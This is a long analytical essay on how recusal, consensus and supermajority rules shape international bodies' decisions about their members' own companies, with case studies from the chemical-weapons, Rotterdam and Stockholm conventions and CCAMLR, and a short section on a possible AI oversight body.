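# Recusal and supermajority rules in international bodies that oversee their members' own companies and citizens

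## What an international body can decide about a member's companies and citizens

Several international organisations check what private companies and individuals do. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors into commercial chemical plants. The International Seabed Authority supervises firms that explore the deep ocean floor for metals, and regional fisheries commissions list ships that break catch rules. An oversight body of this sort, whether a permanent organisation or a regular meeting of a treaty's members, can inspect, list, order or penalise, and it usually decides by the votes of its member states. One of the voters is often the home state of the company in question, meaning the state where the company has its registration, its base or its management. (A person's home state is the state of citizenship; a ship's is the state whose flag it flies.)

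Treaty drafters have two main tools for decisions about a member's own companies and citizens. Recusal keeps an interested state or person out of a decision, by rule or by choice. A supermajority rule requires a share of the votes above one half, such as two-thirds, which determines how many states can pass a decision and how many can block one. How much either tool matters depends on what the body can do to a company, and its powers are more limited than one might expect.

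### From the treaty to the company

Treaties bind states. Under Article 26 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969*, in Trans-Lex's text, a treaty binds "the parties to it", and under Article 27 a party cannot use its domestic law to justify failing to perform the treaty. A private company, such as a chemical manufacturer, is not a party, so the treaty does not bind it directly.

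The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty behind the OPCW, reaches companies and citizens through its members' national laws. Under Article VII, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site reproduces, each state must prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people and companies) on its territory from doing anything the convention forbids to states, and must back the ban with criminal law. It must also apply that criminal law to its citizens abroad. This duty does not extend to its companies' plants in other countries, which are the responsibility of the states where they stand. Each state also sets up a National Authority, an office that deals with the OPCW. OPCW staff explain on the organisation's website that these national laws matter so much because inspections cover private chemical enterprises as well as government facilities.

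If a private firm makes a forbidden chemical agent, international inspectors report what they find to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board of 41 states. The Council consults the state involved and, under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article VIII The Organization*, can ask it to fix the problem by a deadline. The state's own police, prosecutors and courts are then responsible for dealing with the firm. If they fail to, the Conference, where all members sit, can act under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XII Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance*. It may suspend some of the state's rights under the convention, recommend collective measures to the other members, or refer a grave case to the United Nations. All of these measures operate between states, and none orders the firm to do anything.

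Seabed mining comes closest to an exception. A mining company holds a contract with the Seabed Authority itself and is subject to the Authority's regulations, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea still requires a state to sponsor the company. *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), an advisory opinion from the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), explains that the convention "binds only States Parties", while companies are subject to domestic law, so a state has to make the company comply. A state does not become a sponsor just because the company has its nationality. It must choose to sponsor the company, and no state is obliged to. If a second state or its nationals effectively control the company, the company needs that state's sponsorship as well.

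### The home state as regulator and as voter

The home state therefore has two roles in the same case. As regulator, it licenses the company, holds the files and decides whether to prosecute. It also votes, as a member of the oversight body, on whether the company broke the rules and what should follow.

A government voting on its own company is unlikely to be neutral, even if it acts in good faith. The company's taxes and wages stay largely at home, while the danger the treaty addresses falls on many countries. A government that honestly weighs the harms and benefits to its own citizens will therefore be more lenient toward the company than the membership as a whole would be. Security gives it another reason for leniency where the company supplies its armed forces, or where an inspection might expose matters unrelated to the treaty.

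A state also has a less obvious interest in the outcome, because a finding against its company can lead to a finding against the state itself. In the seabed regime, a sponsoring state is not liable for damage its contractor causes if it had adopted laws and administrative measures "reasonably appropriate" for securing compliance. A finding that the contractor broke the rules raises the question of whether those laws were good enough, so a sponsoring state that votes on its contractor is voting partly on its own record as a regulator.

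The chemical convention reserves Council seats for states with large chemical industries. Under Article VIII, the member states fill the 41 seats by region, and 16 of them go, as a rule, to the states in each region with the "most significant national chemical industry": three in Africa, four in Asia, one in Eastern Europe, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and five in the group of Western European and other states. The arrangement is defensible because these states have the most plants to open to inspectors and the most experience regulating them, and a Council decision that they reject would not achieve much. However, it makes economic interest a factor in who sits on the Council.

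A state whose own firms compete with the accused company may gain from a harsh decision, so removing the home state does not make the panel disinterested.

### The voting terms

*Consensus* is the rule most favourable to a home state. A World Trade Organization (WTO) body decides by consensus if no member present at the meeting formally objects. The organisation's lower-level procedural rules cannot change this definition, according to South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026). Consensus is slightly weaker than unanimity, because a member that stays silent or is absent does not block a decision. Van den Bossche (2025) points out in *In Search of Consensus on WTO Consensus Decision-Making* that any of the 166 members can stop a decision by objecting, and that the only restraint is an expectation that members will save their objections for vital national interests.

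A *simple majority* is more than half of the votes. The UN General Assembly uses it for ordinary questions. A *supermajority* is any larger required share. The General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* require two-thirds for "important questions", which include suspending or expelling a member. Some bodies combine two tests. A qualified-majority decision in the European Union needs the support of 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the population, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*.

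A supermajority can be a fraction of the members *present and voting* or of all members. As the General Assembly uses the phrase, *present and voting* covers only members who vote yes or no, so abstentions are not counted. If 20 states in a body of 41 vote yes, 8 vote no and 13 abstain, the yes side has 71% of those present and voting (20 of 28), which is more than two-thirds. It has only 49% of all members (20 of 41) and would need 8 more votes to reach two-thirds. The OPCW uses both methods. Its Conference counts members present and voting, while its Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes. An abstention in the Council therefore has the same effect as a no vote. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank with an advocacy agenda, complained that frequent abstainers make the threshold harder to reach (FDD 2021).

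A *veto* is one member's power to stop a decision alone. The UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council and gives each a veto. The United States has a veto over major policy decisions at the International Monetary Fund because they need 85% of the votes. The Congressional Research Service puts the American share at 16.49%, which leaves all the other members together with 83.51%.

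Where no single state can block a decision, several may still be able to block it together. The smallest number of votes that can do so is called the *blocking minority*. In the OPCW's 41-member Council it is 14, because the remaining 27 votes fall just short of two-thirds. States with large chemical industries get 16 seats, so they could stop any decision that needs two-thirds if they voted together, although nothing suggests that they form a regular bloc.

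Article 27 of the UN Charter contains a well-known recusal rule. A party to a dispute "shall abstain from voting" when the Security Council makes decisions under Chapter VI, which covers the peaceful settlement of disputes (UN Security Council, *Vote and Majority Required*).

The last element is the *default*, the outcome if a proposal does not get the votes it needs. Usually the body takes no action. In the General Assembly, for instance, a proposal that ties twice counts as rejected. Drafters can instead adopt a *reverse decision rule*, under which a measure goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it.

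Many of these bodies usually decide without a formal vote. According to OPCW's *Executive Council* page, the Council has generally followed consensus in practice. Voting thresholds still matter, because a state that knows it would lose a vote has a reason to settle.

### Five kinds of decision

An oversight body should not apply one of these rules to everything, because it makes at least five kinds of decision about companies and their home states: it sets standards, opens inspections, finds breaches, orders halts and penalises members. In the chemical weapons system, *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), finds a "clear delineation" of responsibilities among the organs. Under the treaty, the vote required and the role of the state concerned also depend on the decision.

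| Decision | Who decides under the Chemical Weapons Convention | Votes | Position of the home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a standard | Conference | Consensus if possible; after a 24-hour wait, two-thirds present and voting | Votes |
| Opening a challenge inspection | Any member can request one; the Council can only stop it | Three-quarters of all Council members to stop it, within 12 hours | Excluded, as is the requesting state |
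| Finding a breach | Council, after reading the inspectors' report | Two-thirds of all Council members | Has a right to take part in the review |
| Ordering a halt | Council, by a request to the home state | Two-thirds of all Council members | Votes if it has a seat |
| Penalising a member | Conference, on the Council's recommendation when it suspends rights | Consensus if possible; after a 24-hour wait, two-thirds present and voting | Votes |

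The case for recusal is weak when the body sets a general standard, because most members will have at least one company that must follow it. Excluding all those members would leave the decision to the states with the least experience of the subject. The exception is a standard that is worded generally but applies to only one company.

Inspections are different because time matters and a mistaken one does fairly little harm. An unfounded inspection disrupts a company and perhaps raises worries about trade secrets, but blocking an inspection can mean losing the evidence. This is presumably why drafters put their boldest voting rule here. Under paragraph 17 of the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, a challenge inspection, which one member requests at a site in another member's territory, goes ahead unless 31 of the 41 Council members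 vote against it within 12 hours. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. The same paragraph also requires recusal. According to FDD, however, the OPCW and its director-general cannot ask for an investigation of a suspicious site on their own authority, so a government has to be willing to make the accusation.

Whether a breach occurred is, at least in principle, a question of fact, and both the accuser and the accused will have something to say about it. Article IX therefore gives both states, which it had earlier excluded, the right to participate in the review of the inspectors' report. A drafter could, however, grant states the right to be heard without giving them a vote.

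An order to halt is probably the hardest of the five decisions. The company and its home state bear the costs at once, delay may be dangerous, and the home state has to enforce the order. The chemical convention does not really give its Council this power over companies. The Council asks a state to "redress the situation within a specified time", and it would be the state that closed a plant. A body that could stop a company's work directly would need a rule that this convention cannot supply.

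A high voting threshold does less harm when the decision is whether to penalize a member, because such penalties are slower and the state itself is the accused. In other international bodies too, the strictest voting rules tend to cover money, security and treaty amendments, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). That paper is a self-described rough note, based partly on conversations with language models, and is useful only for orientation.

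### Why the problem is acute for AI

Chemical plants exist in most countries. Leading AI developers do not. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea had 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. Companies made over 90% of the notable models; OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone accounted for 42. (The survey assigns a model to a country by where its authors' institutions are, so the figures can count a model twice and only approximate the home state in the legal sense.)

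Those two home states have a great deal at stake. The Next Web (2026) reported that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, including $218 billion in California, and $12.4 billion in China. The race was also close in March 2026, when Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one. An order to halt one company's work could give the other country the lead, so the home state has a security reason to vote no and its main rival has an equally strong reason to vote yes.

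Proposals for AI oversight bodies have only partly dealt with this. The literature review *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and simple majority as an open design question. *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, a draft treaty clause from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, borrows its remedies from Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Borrowed voting rules would work differently for AI. Under consensus, the United States or China could block any decision alone. In a 41-seat council with a two-thirds rule, the two together would be 12 votes short of a blocking minority. The other members could outvote both, but would then depend on one of the two to carry out the decision.

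## How consensus rules let members protect their own industries

When an international body decides by consensus, a government can shield its own companies by objecting. The Rotterdam Convention, a treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals, has decided its most important questions this way since it took effect in 2004. Its meetings provide a long record of which governments object and what they have at stake. They can also be compared with meetings of the Stockholm Convention, which aims to eliminate the most persistent toxic chemicals. The two conventions have much the same members and meet alongside each other, but Stockholm's members can vote if they fail to reach consensus.

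### What a Rotterdam listing does

Annex III of the Rotterdam Convention lists pesticides and industrial chemicals. An exporting country must ensure that no listed chemical goes to a country that has not agreed to import it. Because importing governments can still agree, a listing is not a ban, as Chasek (2023) stresses in *The Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure*. Many governments nevertheless treat it as one or fear that a ban will follow.

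The process for listing a chemical usually begins when governments ban or severely restrict it at home and report this to the convention's secretariat. Once valid reports have come in from two regions of the world, the Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts, checks them against the treaty's criteria and can recommend a listing. The Conference of the Parties, which includes all the members, then decides by consensus, as Article 22 requires.

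Opponents of a listing under the Rotterdam Convention say it reduces their trade. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's code on pesticides treats listed pesticides as highly hazardous, and Argentina argues that private certification bodies then shut its farmers out of markets. There is little evidence for this. Observers replied that the certifiers had blacklisted many of these pesticides before any listing, according to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025), Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of that year's meetings. The convention's draft report (2025) records that one delegate cited a study that found no conclusive effect of listing on the price of certain pesticides or on international trade in them.

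Staying off the list may still benefit a producer. In 2025, Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and some trade unions suggested that the asbestos lobby uses the failure to list its product to argue that it is safe to use and needs no health label. *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), the Bulletin's daily reports, describ ​es their comments.

### Nearly twenty years of chrysotile

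Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a mineral fibre used in roofing, cement and brake pads. It causes mesothelioma and cancers of the lung, larynx and ovary, and it is the only form of asbestos not on the Rotterdam list. The Chemical Review Committee recommended listing it in 2006. The parties accepted that it met the criteria, but they have not listed it at any meeting since.

The objectors have changed over time. In 2011 they included Canada, Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Vietnam, according to a UN spokesman (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada was still mining chrysotile for export at the time. In 2022, Chasek reports, the opponents included Kazakhstan, Russia, Zimbabwe, India and Pakistan, all of which still used chrysotile. Russia and Kazakhstan also mine most of the world's supply, and India is a major importer.

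At the May 2025 meeting, 33 countries and the European Union spoke in favour of listing chrysotile. Russia and Kyrgyzstan said there was no evidence that it was harmful, and Kazakhstan called the evidence insufficient. Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan cited chrysotile's importance to their economies, while Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. An employers' confederation from Kazakhstan spoke about jobs in the chrysotile cement industry. The conference postponed the item to its next meeting, due in April 2027.

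Canada, Ukraine and Vietnam were not among the objectors in 2025, but this did not bring a listing any closer. Each opponent who changes sides makes a decision more likely under a majority rule, but under consensus a single remaining opponent can still block it. New opponents can also appear before the last one gives way. Belarus, for example, joined the convention in time for the 2025 meeting and opposed two listings there.

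Kyrgyzstan said it opposed listing mercury because of the possible effect on its "export-oriented mercury industry", Allan and colleagues report. Most governments instead give scientific or procedural reasons, which makes it hard to tell how much an objection is meant to protect an industry. In 2025, for instance, several opponents began to dispute that the chemicals they were blocking met the treaty's criteria.

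The table shows how few objections it took to block consensus. The 2023 figures come from Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 May 2023* (2023), and the 2025 figures come from the Bulletin's summary and daily reports, using the final discussion of each chemical.

| Chemical | Parties opposed in 2023 | Parties opposed in 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbosulfan (insecticide) | 2 | 0 | Listed |
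| Fenthion (pesticide, used against birds) | 2 | 0 | Listed |
| Chrysotile asbestos | 6 | 6 | Deferred |
| Acetochlor (herbicide) | 5 | 4, and 3 more withheld support | Deferred |
| Iprodione (fungicide) | 6 | 4 | Deferred |
| Paraquat (herbicide; two proposals in 2025) | 7 | 5 on each proposal | Deferred |
| Mercury | Not on the agenda | 3 | Deferred |
| Methyl bromide (fumigant) | Not on the agenda | 2, and 1 reservation | Deferred |
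| Chlorpyrifos (insecticide) | Not on the agenda | 1 | Deferred |

The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concludes that producer countries are holding up almost all of the remaining chemicals. That fits chrysotile and mercury, but it seems too simple for the herbicides. The governments that blocked paraquat (Argentina, Ecuador, Guatemala, Paraguay and Venezuela) mainly cited trade barriers, food security and farmers' livelihoods. They were probably protecting their agricultural industries, which buy the chemical, more than the firms that make it.

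### The vote of May 2023

The Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to add a chemical to Annex III. Its *Amendments* page explains that, under Article 21, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to the treaty itself as a last resort. In principle, they could use this procedure to allow votes on adding chemicals.

Reformers have tried this route twice. Twelve African countries proposed in 2016 to amend Article 22, which contains the consensus rule, but withdrew the proposal in 2019, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *Proposed amendments*. Switzerland, Australia and Mali then led a more cautious proposal to leave Annex III unchanged and create an Annex VIII for chemicals that the committee had recommended but the conference had failed to list. Parties that ratified the change could add chemicals to the new annex by a three-quarters vote, and the consent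 procedure would apply only among those parties. Eleven more countries and the United Kingdom joined as sponsors, while Mali dropped out.

Nigeria called for a vote on the proposal on 12 May 2023, the last day of that year's meeting. About thirty countries preferred to defer it. China argued that the new annex was in substance a change to Annex III and so needed consensus. Russia and Saudi Arabia said that the sponsors had altered the text too much since submitting it and would have to give six months' notice again. Russia twice appealed against the president's decision to proceed, and each appeal required a secret ballot. The president won the first with 90 of the 141 votes and the second with 95 of 141.

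In the vote on the amendment itself, 92 of the 132 parties present and voting supported it, just under 70%. To reach three-quarters, either seven of the 40 opponents would have had to switch sides, making 99 votes in favor, or ten would have had to abstain, leaving 92 of 122.

No chemical on the agenda in 2023 had more than seven declared opponents, yet 40 parties voted against the new annex. So most of them were not defending a chemical they were blocking at that meeting. Some had legal objections, and others thought the conference had not yet exhausted its efforts at consensus. Kenya and Lesotho, which had both sponsored the African proposal of 2016, were among those that wanted to defer. Many parties probably also wanted to keep the power to block in case they needed it later. Argentina, for example, supported consensus in 2023 and supported listing chrysotile in 2025, but opposed listing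 paraquat, iprodione, acetochlor and mercury. Under consensus, a government in that position loses some decisions it would like but keeps the power to block others.

Even if the new annex had passed, it would have been slow to take effect, because three-quarters of all parties would first have had to ratify it, according to the sponsors' brochure (Rotterdam Convention, 2023). With 165 parties, that meant 124 ratifications, 32 more than the number of votes in favour.

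In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed that an item that failed at three ordinary meetings should drop off the agenda, although a party could reintroduce it with new data. Colombia, the European Union, Guinea, Tonga and others suggested instead that the conference should vote on a chemical after three failed attempts, according to Allan and colleagues. Kazakhstan eventually withdrew its proposal. If it had passed, a government could have removed chrysotile from the agenda by objecting for a few more years.

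### One insecticide under two treaties

The joint meetings of April and May 2025 come close to a natural experiment, because both conventions considered the same insecticide, chlorpyrifos, which damages the nervous system. The Stockholm Convention's parties agreed on 4 May to eliminate its production and use. The next day, the Rotterdam Convention's parties took up a milder measure, which would only require exporters to get the importing country's consent, and by 8 May they had failed to agree on it.

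The voting rules are an obvious explanation for the difference between the Stockholm and Rotterdam conventions. Article 21(3) of the Stockholm Convention allows a three-quarters vote of the parties present and voting once they have exhausted all efforts at consensus, and Article 22 applies the same procedure to the lists of chemicals. Membership does not explain the difference, because the four governments that opposed the Rotterdam listing when the conference first discussed it, Russia, Belarus, India and Ecuador, belong to both treaties. Allan and colleagues report that Russia was the only party to object from the floor by the final session, although two parties had still objected in the smaller negotiating group.

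However, the Stockholm parties do not appear to have voted on chlorpyrifos. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions neither a vote nor a threat of one, and Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reports that a campaigner from Pesticide Action Network India called the outcome a "global consensus". If the voting rule made a difference, it was by changing how governments bargained.

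In 2015 India strongly opposed listing pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, but the parties to the Stockholm Convention listed it anyway in the convention's first vote, according to PAN International's *Decisions taken at the 2015 Conference of the Parties*. In 2025 India was again the main opponent, this time of listing chlorpyrifos. An Indian manufacturers' association estimated that the country made 24,000 tonnes of chlorpyrifos, nearly 48% of the total, and exported half of it (Down To Earth, *United Nations Environment Programme's proposal to list chlorpyrifos as POP*). India objected on the first day of the meeting that farmers had no alternatives. But it knew from the 2015 vote that the parties might list the chemical over its objection, so it had good reason to negotiate over the terms.

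The convention's expert committee had recommended exemptions for seven uses. The final decision has 22, and the committee did not review the additions, according to Pesticide Action & Agroecology Network's *PAN International at Stockholm* (2025). Eighteen of the exemptions are for pests on particular crops, including rice, cotton and chickpeas, for which the pesticide is also important in India. The other four cover locusts, leaf-cutting ants, cattle ticks and timber in building foundations. According to AgriBusiness Global's trade-press report *India*, the manufacturers' association led the opposition with the Indian government's support, and the result was five years of exemptions for production and use.

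India had another reason not to block the decision. During the meeting, the European Union described India as an "opt-in party", meaning that a new listing binds India only if it separately ratifies that listing. Other parties can opt out within a year of formal notice. The United Nations' *Amendments to Annex A* (2025) gave that notice on 16 December 2025, so the chlorpyrifos listing takes effect on 16 December 2026 for parties that have not opted out.

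The voting rule was one of at least three differences between the two treaties. The Stockholm parties could also trade exemptions, and India could accept a decision that would not bind it. A Rotterdam listing leaves less to negotiate, since a chemical is either subject to the consent procedure or not. The effects of these differences are hard to separate. India might have accepted the same exemptions under a pure consensus rule, though it could then have held out for more or blocked the listing. The pentachlorophenol vote is better evidence that the rule itself matters, because India did not give way and the listing went ahead.

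The exemptions may even have made the Rotterdam listing harder to get. They allow some production and trade to continue, and a consent requirement would apply to that trade, including India's exports. According to the International Pollutants Elimination Network, a campaign group cited in Down To Earth's *Rotterdam Convention deadlocked on chlorpyrifos as countries resist transparency*, Russian companies make products from chlorpyrifos and import others from India and the European Union. A government could therefore accept elimination with exemptions and, without contradicting itself, resist more scrutiny of what the exemptions allow.

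### The *Palmer*

The chemicals cases concern whole industries, but consensus rules also apply to decisions about a single ship, such as the Russian fishing vessel *Palmer*. The *Palmer* was working in the Southern Ocean, where the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) sets the fishing rules and decides matters of substance by consensus.

In January 2020 a New Zealand air patrol photographed the *Palmer* in a part of the Ross Sea region that was closed to fishing. New Zealand presented the sighting as evidence of illegal fishing. Russia disputed this, citing tracking data that placed the ship elsewhere. At the annual meeting later that year, other members wanted to add the *Palmer* to the commission's blacklist of vessels that fish illegally. Russia refused, and because the decision required consensus, the ship stayed off the list.

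The aerial photographs and tracking data contradicted each other, which called for an investigation, and Russia may have sincerely doubted New Zealand's account. But Russia was also responsible for supervising the ship, and the consensus rule let it stop the other members from reaching a finding, however convincing they found the evidence.

CCAMLR's *2025/26 Contracting Party IUU Vessel List* (2025), the blacklist for ships from states that have joined the convention, has the entry "No vessels listed". (IUU stands for illegal, unreported and unregulated fishing.) Because listing a ship requires consensus, outsiders can't tell from the empty list whether all the members obeyed the rules or some protected ships that broke them. CCAMLR has a separate list for ships from countries outside the convention, and those countries have no vote they could use to keep a ship off it.

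### What can be said for consensus

The best argument for consensus is that international bodies depend on their members to carry out decisions. Under the Rotterdam Convention, the exporting state has to stop shipments to countries that have not consented. If the other parties had outvoted Russia on chrysotile, they would still have needed Russian officials to control Russian exports. Governments willing to control their exports can do so without a listing. One delegate told the 2025 meeting that his region already asks for explicit consent before it exports chlorpyrifos to any country. A vote would mainly add duties for unwilling exporters, who are the least likely to perform them well.

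A listing over Russia's objection would still be useful, despite this limit on what voting can achieve. It would give importing countries an official guidance document and a treaty obligation to invoke against the exporter. Many of them lack the staff to assess chemicals themselves, which is why governments created the convention. A listing would also apply to every other exporter, including those that had not objected.

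Consensus may also help a treaty attract members, since governments join more readily when they cannot be outvoted. The Rotterdam Convention has 167 parties, including the main producers of several chemicals on its agenda. The Stockholm Convention has more, 186, even though it allows votes on listings. But it also lets members opt out of a listing, so its size does not show that governments would accept binding majority decisions. It does suggest that a treaty can allow votes and still have nearly universal membership if outvoted members can avoid being bound.

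China and India defended consensus in 2023 on grounds of fairness. China said that voting on matters of substance would subject the minority to the majority and harm all parties. India said that the 40 opponents of the new annex represented more than half of the world's population. Nobody can check that figure exactly because the ballot was secret, but it is plausible with China and India both opposed. One vote per country gives small states far more influence than their populations would justify. This is a reason to weight votes or require more than one kind of majority, but it does not justify letting Kyrgyzstan, with about seven million people, block a listing on behalf of its own mercury industry.

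Defenders of consensus can also point to agreements that came after years of refusal. Fenthion met the listing criteria in 2015 and went onto the Rotterdam list in 2025 without any objection. Carbosulfan took eight years from the committee's recommendation. Delegates did not know exactly why the opposition to fenthion had ended. The earlier objectors had worried about how to control the quelea, a bird that destroys grain crops in Africa, and the secretariat had recently held a webinar on other ways to control it. Allan and colleagues report that one experienced observer thought this kind of help might have changed the objectors' minds. If so, the long negotiation dealt with the problem behind the objection, which a vote in 2015 would not have done.

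The fenthion case is a poor guide to chrysotile asbestos, however. Other governments can help a country that uses a pesticide switch to a substitute, but a country that mines asbestos loses sales when its customers switch, so giving those customers technical help does not remove its objection. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, countries that used the two pesticides listed in 2025 had previously opposed listing them. This suggests that waiting is more likely to overcome opposition from users than from producers, although two cases are limited evidence.

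Delay also does more damage in some decisions than in others. Listing fenthion was still useful after a ten-year wait. But evidence of where a ship was fishing on a particular day gets harder to check with time, and if blacklisting takes ten years, the ship may have been scrapped or changed owners by then.

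## How high to set the majority and how to weight the votes

If a treaty lets its members vote, its drafters have to choose a threshold. An oversight body can act against a home state with several allies if the threshold is low, but that state and its allies have a good chance of blocking the decision if it is high. The drafters also have to decide what the threshold is a share of and whether every member's vote counts equally. Depending on these choices, excluding the home state from the vote may have no effect.

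### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out the standard account of how high to set a majority in 1962. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, they ask which voting rule a rational member would choose for a group at the outset. Under any rule, other members may take decisions that harm the member, and reaching a decision takes time and effort. The expected harm, C, falls as the number of members who must agree rises, and it reaches zero under unanimity because the member can then block anything it dislikes. The time and effort needed to reach decisions, D, rise with the same number. The best rule for the member requires K votes out of N, where K is the number at which the sum of C and D is lowest.

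Bargaining costs (D) rise most steeply near unanimity. At low thresholds, if one member asks too much for its support, the others can turn to someone else. Near unanimity they have no one else, so holding out becomes a sensible strategy. Buchanan and Tullock think that under unanimity these costs might approach infinity in a large group, if they include the value of agreements never reached. The long deadlock over chrysotile asbestos, in a treaty with more than 160 parties, fits this well.

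They also conclude that a group should use different rules for different kinds of decisions. Members may reasonably insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away existing property rights. In their example, a zoning board that wants to change the permitted use of a plot may need the consent of nearly all the neighbouring owners. Members have less reason to insist on this for ordinary public business, such as getting householders to remove fire hazards.

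An order to close a chemical plant could belong in either group. The home state sees the order as taking away something it already has. To the other members, the plant is like a fire hazard next door. The home state's C is therefore high at every threshold short of unanimity, and the other members' C is much lower. They will disagree about which threshold gives the lowest total, and the theory offers no way to choose between their answers.

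Buchanan and Tullock also assume that nobody can tell in advance which members will be on the winning side. Members of an oversight body can often make a good guess. A state with a large industry knows it will defend companies more often than accuse them, and a state without one knows the reverse. States with large industries therefore have a reason to bargain for high thresholds while the treaty is being drafted, regardless of what threshold would suit the membership as a whole.

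### One decision in a council of 25

If a decision needs k of n votes, then n − k + 1 votes block it, because they leave its supporters one vote short. In a council of 25 members with one vote each, a simple majority is 13, and 13 votes also block. Two-thirds is 17, so 9 votes block. Three-quarters is 19, so 7 votes block. Under consensus k equals n, and one objection is enough. (Under a reverse decision rule, the opponents of a measure are the ones who need k votes.)

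Suppose the council has to decide whether a company broke the rules. The home state and six allies vote no, 13 members vote yes and five abstain. The result depends on the rule:

| Votes needed | Home state votes | Home state excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of those voting | Passes (13 of 20, 65%) | Passes (13 of 19, 68.4%) |
| Two-thirds of those voting | Fails (65%) | Passes (68.4%) |
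| Three-quarters of those voting | Fails (65%) | Fails (68.4%) |
| Simple majority of all members | Passes (13 of the 13 needed) | Passes (13 of the 13 needed) |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails (13 of the 17 needed) | Fails (13 of the 16 needed) |
| Consensus | Fails (seven objections) | Fails (six objections) |

Recusal changes the result in only one of the six rows, the one where the council needs two-thirds of the votes cast. Under that rule, the supporters need at least two yes votes for every no vote. With seven no votes, they need 14 and have only 13. Recusal removes one of the no votes, which lowers the requirement to 12, so they win.

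Recusal can matter more when the threshold is higher. Under a simple majority of votes cast, one no vote cancels one yes vote, so excluding the home state changes the result only if the vote would otherwise have been tied. Under a three-quarters rule, one no vote cancels three yes votes. If all five abstainers had voted yes, the supporters would have had 18 of 25 votes, or 72%, and lost. Without the home state, they would have had 18 of 24, exactly three-quarters, and won. But a higher threshold also makes it easier for the home state's allies to block a decision by themselves.

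Consensus minus one is the extreme case. It removes the home state's veto but leaves every other member with one, so it works only when the home state has no allies on the council. In this example the home state has six allies, and any one of them could block the decision.

The accusers can also win without recusal. If they persuade one of the five abstainers to vote yes, they have 14 of 21 votes, exactly two-thirds, even with the home state voting. In a close case, persuading one abstainer may be easier than winning an argument over whether the home state should be allowed to vote.

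### What the majority is a share of

A treaty that sets a threshold such as two-thirds must also specify what the fraction applies to, such as votes cast or all members. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) argues that this counting base is at least as important as the fraction. He imagines a 100-member legislature in which at least 51 members must be present and vote. If exactly 51 do, a simple majority of votes cast is 26. Requiring two-thirds of votes cast raises the number to 34. Requiring a simple majority of all members raises it to 51, so everyone present would have to agree.

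This matters for a home state because of the five abstainers. A count of votes cast leaves them out, but under a rule of two-thirds of all members, the accusers would need four of them to vote in favor, or three if the home state were excluded.

Abstaining also suits governments that would rather not take sides. A small state that trades heavily with the home state may believe the company broke the rules but not want to vote for that finding. Under an all-members rule, its abstention protects the company, and it can tell the accusers it was only waiting for more evidence. Vermeule calls this the "strategic ambiguity of nonparticipation" and quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint that a legislator who stays away betrays his duty without risking his reputation.

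Vermeule partly defends the practice because it can free voters from pressure by narrow interests. That defence seems weaker for a body that supervises companies. A government under pressure from a company's home state can most easily escape it by abstaining. If the council counts all members, abstaining helps block the decision, which is what the home state wants. Counting only votes cast lets the government avoid offending a trading partner without helping to block the decision.

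If only votes cast are counted, a few members can decide for everyone. When 13 members of the council of 25 vote, nine are enough for two-thirds, and a finding against a major power by nine states might not carry much weight. India's Parliament avoids this problem for most constitutional amendments by requiring both two-thirds of the members present and voting and a majority of the total membership. In the council, the 13 supporters would meet the second requirement exactly, and would meet the first if the home state were excluded. This combination seems sensible for findings of breach, since it guarantees a minimum of support and keeps most abstentions from working as no votes.

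When a majority is set as a share of all members, a recused home state that is still counted as a member has the same effect on the result as if it had voted no. Suppose that a council of 25 needs two-thirds of all members and 16 vote yes. If the treaty removes the home state from the count, 16 of 24 is enough. If the treaty only takes away the home state's vote, the supporters need 17 of 25 and lose.

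### Giving some members more votes

Giving each state one vote treats the smallest and largest members alike. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) gives two reasons for departing from this rule. First, a typical decision affects more people in a large state. Second, large states may take less part in an organisation that gives them little influence, or try to undo its decisions behind the scenes. The second reason applies with some force to home states, because an oversight body depends on them to carry out its decisions against companies.

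Deciding who may vote matters more when votes are weighted. If the home state in the council of 25 had seven votes instead of one, the vote would be 13 to 13, and the proposal would fail even under a simple majority. Excluding the home state would restore the original result of 13 to 6. Recusal would therefore decide this company's case, whereas it made no difference under a simple majority with equal votes.

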